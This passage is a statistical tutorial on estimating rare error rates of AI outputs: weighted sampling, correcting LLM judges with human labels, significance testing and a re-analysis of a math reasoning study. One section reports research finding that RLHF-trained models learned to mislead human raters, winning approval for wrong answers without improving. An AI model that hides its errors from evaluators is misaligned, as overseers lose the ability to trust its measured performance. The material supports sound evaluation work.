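In production, sampling with risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, with 10,000 labels and 0.5% of posts violating, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because the effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of labels.

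The effective sample size can miss other problems. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores much less accurate, the estimate stayed unbiased but its interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed because it doesn't account for how many violations the sample contains, so Pinterest also monitors that count.

### False positives in the automated labels

Weighting corrects for how the system selects posts, but it can't correct wrong labels. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the language model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is

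0.90 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% = 0.19%

A labeller that wrongly flags one acceptable post in a thousand thus inflates the measured prevalence by 90%. If it caught only half of the violating posts, the measured prevalence would still be 50% too high. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

The company normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between automated and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. The first condition is hard to check for very rare content. If the measured prevalence is 0.1%, the threshold is a false positive rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below that threshold requires about 30,000 verified negative posts with no false flags.

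These posts must also represent what users see. Pinterest tests its labellers on sets of posts that policy experts have labelled. On one such set, the labellers' false positive rates ranged from 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4.5 points above. Differences that large would far exceed a prevalence of 0.1%, so the set presumably contains much harder posts than the daily stream. Pinterest also sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating error rates from such samples, with the same weights, because the labeller may make more mistakes on popular or risky posts.

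On some days, the estimate depends on a few posts with large weights. When prevalence jumps, the system labels the sampled posts again and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts. This is a sensible use of expert time, since false positives tend to push the series upwards. But investigating rises more than falls could bias the series, because experts who review only flagged posts can't find violations that the language model missed.

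### Correcting a judge with human labels

Most AI teams use a simpler setup, in which a language model (the *judge*) labels thousands of outputs and people label a few hundred of them. Lee and colleagues use the human labels as the validation set for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on the validation set and subtracts that difference:

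error rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the validation set)

Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of 10,000 outputs. In a random validation set of 200, people find four errors (2.0%) and the judge flags eight outputs (4.0%). The corrected estimate is 5.0% + (2.0% − 4.0%), or 3.0%. A judge as accurate as the rater in the worked case will disagree with the correct label on about eight of the 200 outputs, so the correction depends on those disagreements.

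A poor judge can make this estimate worse than the human labels alone. *PPI++* therefore multiplies both of the judge's rates by a number λ. The estimate ignores the judge when λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone.

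For yes-or-no labels, the best choice of λ gives almost the same result as a weighted average. The team calculates the human-labeled error rate separately for validation outputs that the judge flagged and those it passed, then weights each rate by that group's share of all outputs. In the worked case, this gives 5% × 42% + 95% × 0.95%, or 3.0%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI++ is more precise than PPI, which is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. The table applies their formulas to rare errors to show how many human labels a judge can save. It assumes a true error rate of 3%, 200 correct human labels and unlimited outputs for the judge, and shows how many human labels on randomly chosen outputs would give an equally precise estimate. In the last row, the judge's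 flags determine which outputs people label, as in the example with two groups.

| Method | Judge with 70% sensitivity, 97% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 200 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 76 | 620 |
| PPI | 154 | 740 |
| PPI++ | 276 | 820 |
| Targeted sampling, most efficient split | 427 | 1,370 |

With the weaker judge, a team would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan-Gladen correction or ordinary PPI. PPI++ reduces the variance by 27%, which matches the worked case's kappa of 0.27 because both measure how much of the variation in labels the judge shares with the truth. A judge saves more labels when the team uses it to help choose the validation set than when they use it only for the correction.

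The large savings in the last column are the least certain. They rely on the normal approximation, but a better judge's misses are rarer and so take more human labels to find. The better judge here misses only three errors in every 1,000 outputs, so a random validation set of 200 contains none of these misses about 55% of the time. With the most efficient targeted split, the figure is about 60%. When the set contains none, the estimate tends to be too low and its interval too narrow.

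The simulations by Chen and colleagues don't cover this situation. The lowest true rate they tested was 10%, and the simulated judges had sensitivities and specificities of 60% to 80%. All the corrected methods had coverage close to the intended 90%, except that the Rogan-Gladen intervals were often wider than necessary. With the least accurate judges, those intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The smallest validation sets had 20 labels. At the worked case's error rate, 54% of sets that small would contain no errors, so they couldn't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

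Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They took three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the validation set.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 100% | 76–96 |
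| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ and equivalent methods | Close to 90% | 27–30 |

PPI++ has the narrowest valid intervals in this comparison, but the table omits the intervals from human labels alone. By the textbook formula, 41 to 49 votes split almost evenly give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges saved no human labels here. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on other Chatbot Arena data, where none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

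### When the validation set has a different error rate

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains valid when errors are more common in the validation set than in the outputs being measured. Suppose the team builds a validation set of 100 errors and 100 sound outputs. The worked-case judge flags 73 of the 200, or 36.5%, while human raters label 50% as errors. PPI adds the 13.5-point difference to the judge's 5.0% and gives an error rate of 18.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 3.0%.

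PPI and PPI++ require a validation set drawn at random from the outputs being measured, or one sampled with known probabilities and weighted accordingly. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the validation set as on the outputs being measured. This may not hold if the team collected its known errors from another model or chose only obvious ones.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide validation labels between errors and sound outputs. Their formula gives

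sound outputs / errors ≈ (share passed / share flagged) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

In the worked case, the formula gives six sound outputs per error, and a calculation without its approximations gives 12. A random sample has 32 sound outputs per error, so the team would want a sample with a higher share of errors. Finding those errors can take more work than labelling them, since a person has to read about 33 random outputs to find one.

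### Testing a limit and constraining the judge

A developer may only need to show that a model's error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-line formula for the measured rate to calculate what the judge would measure if the model's true error rate were equal to the limit. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the measured rate and in the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. The model passes if its measured rate is below the result.

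With the worked-case judge, a 5% limit on the true error rate becomes a limit of 3% + 0.67 × 5%, or 6.35%, on the measured rate. If the team has 10,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, six of them errors, the margin lowers the cutoff to 3.9%. A model with a true error rate of 3% has a measured rate of about 5.0%, so by the method's large-sample formula it passes only about 22% of the time. An exact test on the 200 human labels alone would pass it 28% of the time. If the team knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the cutoff would be 5.9% and the model would nearly always pass.

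Feng and colleagues say their method guarantees control of false certifications, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of verified errors, so the guarantee offers little protection with six errors. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for rare failures or very small validation sets and suggest Clopper-Pearson limits as a possible improvement. In their experiments, tests based on PPI were usually more likely than their own method to pass a safe model. They value their method partly because it shows how accurate the judge is and whether a better one would help.

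In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rate and the judge's accuracy together, but restrict the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate to 75% Bayesian credible intervals calculated from the validation set. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimated the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

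If the allowed range for the judge's accuracy excludes the true value, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. For rare failures, an incorrect false positive rate matters most. In the worked case, setting this rate one point too high lowers the estimated error rate by about 1.4 points if there are many judge labels. If the validation set has six false flags on 194 sound outputs, the allowed range for the false positive rate is about 2% to 5%. At a sensitivity of 70%, that range is compatible with any true error rate from 0% to 4.3%. If the validation set contains no errors, the range for sensitivity is 12.5% to 87.5%, which comes entirely from the prior. Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the ranges and to estimate the error rate.

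### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Pinterest uses expert labels and majority votes of three reviewers, although its tests show that human labels vary in quality. On two policies, a majority of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

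Suppose a perfect judge correctly reports an error rate of 3%, but one ordinary worked-case rater labels the validation set. On average, that rater reports 5%. PPI adds the two-point difference to the judge's rate and gives 5%:

3% + (5% − 3%) = 5%

The Rogan-Gladen correction also gives 5%, because the judge appears to catch only 42% of the items that the rater flagged as errors. More judge labels would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. If the validation labels came from a majority vote of three such raters, both methods would give 2.6%. For contested content, the corrected rate likewise depends on the views of whoever labelled the validation set.

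Targeted sampling magnifies the effect of some human mistakes on the estimated error rate. If the worked-case rater replaces the expert in the example with two groups, they will wrongly label as errors about six of the 200 outputs that the classifier passed. Each counts as 47.5 errors, so together they add 2.8 percentage points to the estimated rate. A team should therefore have a second expert check every error found in that group. This takes only about seven extra judgements here and removes most of the inflation, though it won't recover errors that the first rater missed.

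## When is a reported difference between two training methods real?

A gap between two published error rates can have several causes besides a better training method. One model may by chance have been tested on easier items, raters may find one model's errors harder to spot, or one training run may have gone unusually well. Significance tests account only for the first of these causes.

### Tests for separate and shared items

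*Fisher's exact test* compares two models judged on separate items. It takes the total number of errors as fixed and gives the probability that chance would divide them at least as unevenly. In the math study by Uesato and colleagues, both raters flagged about 4 of 190 solutions from the Few-shot+Final-Answer RL model and none of 190 from the SFT+ORM-RL model. If the models were equally good, the probability that all four flagged solutions would come from the first model is

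(190 × 189 × 188 × 187) / (380 × 379 × 378 × 377) = 0.06

An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is 0.12.

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference could be, so a report should also give an interval for the difference. Robert Newcombe proposed one in 1998 that combines the two models' Wilson intervals. Write p₁ and p₂ for the higher and lower observed rates, and L and U for the lower and upper Wilson limits of each:

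lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − L₁)² + (U₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √[(U₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − L₂)²]

Averaged over the two raters, the same two models have about 24 and 7 flagged solutions. The gap is 8.9 percentage points, with an interval from 3.5 to 14.7.

When both models answer the same prompts, McNemar's test treats each prompt on which exactly one of them errs as a coin toss, because equally good models are equally likely to make that error. Suppose one model fails on 12 of 200 prompts and the other on 4, and they share three failures. That leaves nine prompts on which only the first model fails and one on which only the second does. The probability of a split at least that uneven in ten coin tosses is

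2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.02

Fisher's test on the same totals, 12 and 4, gives 0.07 because it ignores the pairing.

Neither test allows for the choice of raters. If the same people judged many items, a team can resample items and raters together:

1. Draw raters at random from those who took part, with replacement, so that some count twice and others not at all.
2. Draw items in the same way. If the models answered the same prompts, keep each prompt's two answers together.
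3. Recalculate the difference from the labels that the drawn raters gave to the drawn items.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Resampling raters requires an anonymous rater code for each label. It also needs more than a few raters, because resampling three people can't show how much a fourth would have differed. Like any bootstrap, it fails when one model has no flagged items.

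### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

Two models' error rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict. If both rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the rates exceeds 1.96 + 1.96, or 3.9, standard errors. But chance errors in two separate samples partly cancel, so the standard error of the gap is only √2 times that of one rate, and the gap is significant once it exceeds 2.8 times the standard error of one rate. Intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

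In the math study, Few-shot+ORM-RL had about 11 flagged solutions in 190, and Few-shot+Final-Answer RL had about 24 in 190. Their Wilson intervals, 3.3% to 10.1% and 8.6% to 18.1%, overlap. But the interval for the difference, 1.0 to 12.9 points, excludes zero, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03.

The opposite check is more reliable. If one model's rate lies inside the other's interval, and the samples are about the same size, the difference usually isn't significant.

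### Significant results from small studies

A small study can find a significant difference only if the observed gap is large. With 200 items per model, the smallest gap that reaches significance in Fisher's test is six errors against none, or three percentage points. If the true gap is two points, every significant result will exaggerate it.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two such risks. A *type M* (magnitude) error is a significant result that overstates the size of a difference, and a *type S* (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. The table shows what would happen if thousands of studies each judged 200 separate items per model, made no labelling mistakes, and used Fisher's test.

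| True error rates | Studies with a significant result | Average gap in those studies | Share of those that favour the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 13% | 4.7 points | 0.2% |
| 3.8% and 3.4% | 3% | 4.8 points | 25% |

In the first row, the significant studies report an average gap more than twice the true one. In the second, the average reported gap is 12 times the true one, and the worse method comes out ahead in a quarter of the significant studies. Someone who reads only the significant studies could not tell the two rows apart, because the average reported gap is nearly the same in both. With 80% power, significant studies overstate the gap by only about an eighth on average.

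Gelman and Carlin recommend making this calculation after a study as well as before it. It requires a guess at the true difference from outside the study, since the observed difference may be exaggerated. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later reply, disputes the calculation's value for designing or interpreting studies and favours testing whether a difference exceeds some minimum size that would matter. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, concedes that he would not typically use the tools himself, but his reason is that he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all.

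The two approaches are compatible here. If a team cares only about gaps of at least two points, the interval of 3.5 to 14.7 points passes the stricter test because it lies entirely above that threshold, while the interval of 1.0 to 12.9 does not. The exaggeration table shows why even the first gap is probably smaller than it looks, particularly if readers noticed it because it was large. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues more generally for such basic statistics, warning that many evaluations lead to overconfidence in results that might not replicate.

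### The math study, tested

Uesato and colleagues' ranges let us test each comparison under three rules: averaging the raters, counting only solutions both raters flagged, and counting solutions either rater flagged. For the next table, we assume 190 solutions per model and round half-solutions up. The table includes a second version of Few-shot+Final-Answer RL that chooses its answer by majority vote instead of with a reward model. This version has a trace error rate of 19.8%.

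| Comparison | Average of raters | Both flagged | At least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+ORM-RL (3.4%) and SFT+PRM-RL (3.8%) | 7 and 8, p = 1 | 0 and 1, p = 1 | 13 and 14, p = 1 |
| SFT+ORM-RL (3.4%) and Few-shot+Final-Answer RL (12.4%) | 7 and 24, p = 0.002 | 0 and 4, p = 0.12 | 13 and 43, p < 0.001 |
| Few-shot+ORM-RL (5.5%) and Few-shot+Final-Answer RL (12.4%) | 11 and 24, p = 0.03 | 5 and 4, p = 1 | 16 and 43, p < 0.001 |
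| SFT+ORM-RL (3.4%) and SFT (11.4%) | 7 and 22, p = 0.006 | 0 and 9, p = 0.004 | 13 and 34, p = 0.002 |
| SFT (11.4%) and Few-shot+Final-Answer RL with majority vote (19.8%) | 22 and 38, p = 0.035 | 9 and 15, p = 0.29 | 34 and 60, p = 0.003 |

We can't rank the top two models or conclude that they are equally good, because the interval for the difference between them runs from 3.7 points in one direction to 4.8 in the other.

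The gap between 3.4% and 12.4% is clear on the average rate, but about 7 of its 9 points come from solutions that only one rater flagged. In the third row, such solutions account for more than the whole gap. If a solution counts only when both raters flag it, the 12.4% model has a slightly lower rate than the 5.5% model (2.1% against 2.6%).

That reversal rests on a single solution, so it is not evidence that the 5.5% model is worse. The strict rule discards many real errors, which leaves the test with little power, so a p-value of 0.12 does not show that the first two models in the second row are equal. It is still a reason to ask what the raters disagreed about. Solutions from the 12.4% model may contain more errors that are hard to spot, or they may be so badly written that raters flag correct ones. In one solution that Uesato and colleagues print, the model repeats variations on "3 times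 as many girls as boys" for a dozen lines before reaching the right answer. Both explanations count against the model, but only the first means that it makes reasoning errors at a higher rate.

### Forty-five comparisons and a moving set of problems

Ten models allow 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally good, a test with an exact 5% false alarm rate would still produce about two significant differences. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.05 / 45, or about 0.0011. None of the average-rate results in the table meets that threshold. It is strict for comparisons the researchers planned, and a study that names three in advance can use 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, instead. The 12.4% model would then still differ significantly from the headline model, but not from the 5.5% model.

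Selection also affected the final-answer results. Uesato and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning model for five rounds and kept the version with the lowest final-answer error on the test set. If the five versions were equally good and had independent results on the 1,319 problems, the selected version would look about one point better than it was. The actual inflation is smaller because all five versions answered the same problems, but it still makes gaps of a point or less between these models and the others hard to interpret.

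The study concludes that outcome-based and process-based training give similar final-answer error rates. When reward models were used to choose the solutions, the rates were 16.6% and 14.8%. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.2 if we ignore the pairing), but its confidence interval runs from −1 to nearly 5 points, so "similar" is a loose description. A paired test would be more precise, because both models answered every problem.

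Trace errors are harder to pair because raters judged each model only on the problems it had answered correctly, and these differed between models. The headline model answered 87% of problems correctly and the SFT model 78%, so the headline model's set probably included harder problems, which would make its low trace error rate more impressive. But the measure can also mislead, because a model could lower its trace error rate by getting the final answer wrong whenever its reasoning is faulty.

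There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to divide by all problems instead of only the correctly answered ones. By the raters' average, the headline model gives a right answer with faulty reasoning on 3.0% of all problems, the SFT model on 8.9% and the 12.4% model on 10.3%, so the models stay in the same order. The other is to judge two models on problems that both answered correctly and apply McNemar's test. The headline and 12.4% models must have correct answers in common on at least 71% of the test set, or more than 900 problems, so there would have been enough to sample from.

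### What survives

The most secure finding in the study is about how the final answer is selected, not how the models are trained. Three of the trained models appear twice, once using a majority vote to choose the answer and once using an outcome-trained reward model to choose the solution.

| Trained model | Trace error rate with majority vote | With reward model | Solutions both raters flagged |
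|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.4% | 4.4% | 9 and 1 |
| SFT+Final-Answer RL | 12.1% | 3.7% | 9 and 1 |
| Few-shot+Final-Answer RL | 19.8% | 12.4% | 15 and 4 |

The reward model lowers the rate in all three pairs, under both the lenient and the strict rule. Across the three pairs, the majority-vote versions have 33 jointly flagged solutions and the reward-model versions have 6, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 studies. Both versions in each pair use the same trained model, so luck in training it can't explain the result.

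The table also complicates one of the paper's main claims. According to the paper's summary, every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error rate, the lowest being 12.4%. But SFT+Final-Answer RL has a rate of 3.7% when a reward model picks its solutions. It was trained with the same kind of reward as the 12.4% model, but only after learning to imitate human-written solutions. Rewarding final answers therefore doesn't produce faulty reasoning by itself. The evidence fits the narrower claim that when only final answers are rewarded, a model is more likely to reason badly or confusingly if it has never imitated good solutions.

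The five best models have error rates from 3.4% to 4.4%, and these differences don't show which model is best. The error rate was 12.4% with final-answer rewards during training and 5.5% with reward-model scores instead, so a benefit from the change is plausible but unproven.

### Where the 14.0% baseline came from

The paper presents its 3.4% as an improvement on a previous best of 14.0%, which it attributes to Google's PaLM-540B model and two earlier papers. The same row gives a final-answer error rate of 25.6%, which matches the result in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), where PaLM-540B answers 74.4% of the problems correctly.

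The 14.0% seems to come from a different model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 randomly chosen solutions with correct answers from LaMDA 137B, an older Google model. They describe seven as imperfect, which is exactly 14.0%. Uesato and colleagues don't explain their figure, so this is an inference, but the match seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

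If the inference is right, the two rates aren't comparable. Most of the seven solutions had what Wei and colleagues call minor imperfections. Their main text counts two solutions that reached the right answer by coincidence, and their appendix counts one. That would be a rate of 4% or 2%, about the same as the headline 3.4%. Under the math study's own definition of a major mistake, the rate would probably fall between those figures and the rate for all seven solutions. That definition would exclude a true but irrelevant remark about someone's age, but include a statement that guests ate 14 pieces of pie when 14 were left over.

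The samples also differ, because LaMDA 137B solved only about 14% of the problems, presumably the easiest ones. Its 14.0% error rate is based on 7 errors in 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 7% to 26%. The drop in error rate from 14.0% to 3.4% is therefore not reliable evidence of a real improvement. The comparisons within the study are stronger evidence because the same pool of raters applied the same rule.

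### When training makes errors harder to see

Using the same raters and the same rule for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose raters catch 70% of one model's errors but only 40% of the other's, and wrongly flag 3% of each model's error-free items. If the true error rates are 6% and 8%, the measured rates will be 7.0% and 6.0%. The worse model will appear better, and a larger sample will make this false result more statistically significant.

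Training that rewards outputs people approve of can cause such a gap, because a model can earn approval by making fewer errors or by making errors that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on rewards that reflect human preferences. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers whose correctness was already known. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but most paid raters also work under time pressure.

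The math study has a mild version of the same risk. The same pool of raters provided the labels used to train the process-based reward model and to measure trace errors. A model trained against that reward could learn to avoid the mistakes those raters notice and keep the ones they miss. The measured error rate for SFT+PRM-RL is no lower than for SFT+ORM-RL, whose reward model learned from final answers, so there is no sign that this happened. But these data couldn't show it, because detecting it would require checking both models' traces for mistakes the raters miss.

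### One accuracy estimate for two models

The Rogan-Gladen correction can make this problem worse. Teams often measure a rater's or judge's accuracy on one model's outputs and reuse the figures for another model. Write *f* and *J* for the shared false positive rate and Youden's index, f_A and J_A for the correct values for model A, and *r* for its true error rate. The correction then misses the true rate by

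[(f_A − f) + r × (J_A − J)] / J

For rare errors, the first term dominates. Suppose the rater in the worked case wrongly flags 4% of model A's sound outputs instead of 3%, perhaps because model A's style is harder to follow. The corrected rate will then be 1.4 percentage points too high, which is nearly half the true rate of 3%.

Fiedler derives the same kind of formula for automated judges and shows that the shortcut can fail badly. The experiment compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology.

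One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's figures used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate figures | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
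| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected judge already picked the wrong winner, and using the same accuracy figures for both models nearly tripled the error. When both models get the same correction, the false positive rate cancels out of the difference, leaving the raw gap divided by J. Dividing by J restores a gap that noise has shrunk, but it also enlarges a gap created by the judge's bias. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern, with a raw gap of −11.5 points and a corrected gap of −21.8.

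Using separate figures removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly showed which method was better but overestimated the difference, and its interval excludes the true value.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing any figures between them. This check would have clearly revealed the problem in biology, but it isn't sufficient. In math, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet Qwen's lead was still significant under the shared correction. In both subjects, at least a quarter of all answers contained errors. If errors were rare, the check would have to detect differences of a percentage point in the false positive rate, which takes thousands of items verified as sound from each model.

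A safeguard that takes less work is to have an expert check the same share of each model's passed items, chosen at random. If the expert finds many more missed errors in one model's items, the measured gap is not trustworthy. A team that can't have enough items checked should weaken its claim.

### Two models or two methods

A difference between two trained models may come from chance rather than from their training methods. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second run of the same method will produce a somewhat different model. Judging more outputs gives a better estimate of how these two models differ, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary across other runs.

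Suppose two methods have the same average error rate of 3%, but the true rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A team trains one model with each method and judges 10,000 outputs from each without any labelling mistakes. It will find a significant difference about three quarters of the time. The difference will usually be real, since one model does make more errors, but it won't recur when another team repeats the training.

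To compare methods, the team has to treat each training run as one observation. A *t-test* compares two averages using the variation within each group. With three runs per method in this example, the gap would have to be about 2.3 points to reach the 5% level, even if the team measured every run's error rate perfectly. With five runs per method, it would have to be about 1.5 points. A test that uses only the ranking of the runs can't reach the 5% level with three runs per method, because the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs per method, that p-value falls to 0.03.

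Uesato and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their five best models have similar rates, which is some reassurance, but all five began from the same imitation-trained model, so any luck in training that model could have affected all five. The models that began from a prompt have an additional source of variation, because their training started from five randomly chosen examples and other examples could have given a different result. Wang and colleagues tested the same PaLM-540B model and the same method with three sets of hand-written examples, and solved 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4% of the GSM8K problems. These figures concern prompting rather than training, but the four-point range is larger than several of the final-answer gaps in the math study.

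Repeating a large training run is often too expensive. A lab that can't repeat its runs can still report that one model makes fewer errors than another, which is usually what a release decision requires, but it shouldn't attribute the difference to the training method.

### A recent safety claim

The same checks apply to current reports from AI companies. In its October 2025 announcement about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that clinicians reviewed 677 responses from difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

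You can't test a relative reduction without knowing the rates behind it. Suppose half the responses came from each model. If 40% of GPT-4o's responses were undesired, a 39% reduction means about 135 undesired responses from GPT-4o and 82 from the other model, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. If only 10% were undesired, the counts are about 34 and 21, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09. The first case is more realistic, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

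The clinicians' frequent disagreement is a larger concern. A reader would want to know whether the reduction holds among responses that several clinicians judged undesired, and whether the clinicians could tell which model wrote each response. A newer model may express the same bad advice more tactfully, so clinicians may notice less of it. Even if all these checks confirm the reduction, the two products differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which change in training was responsible.
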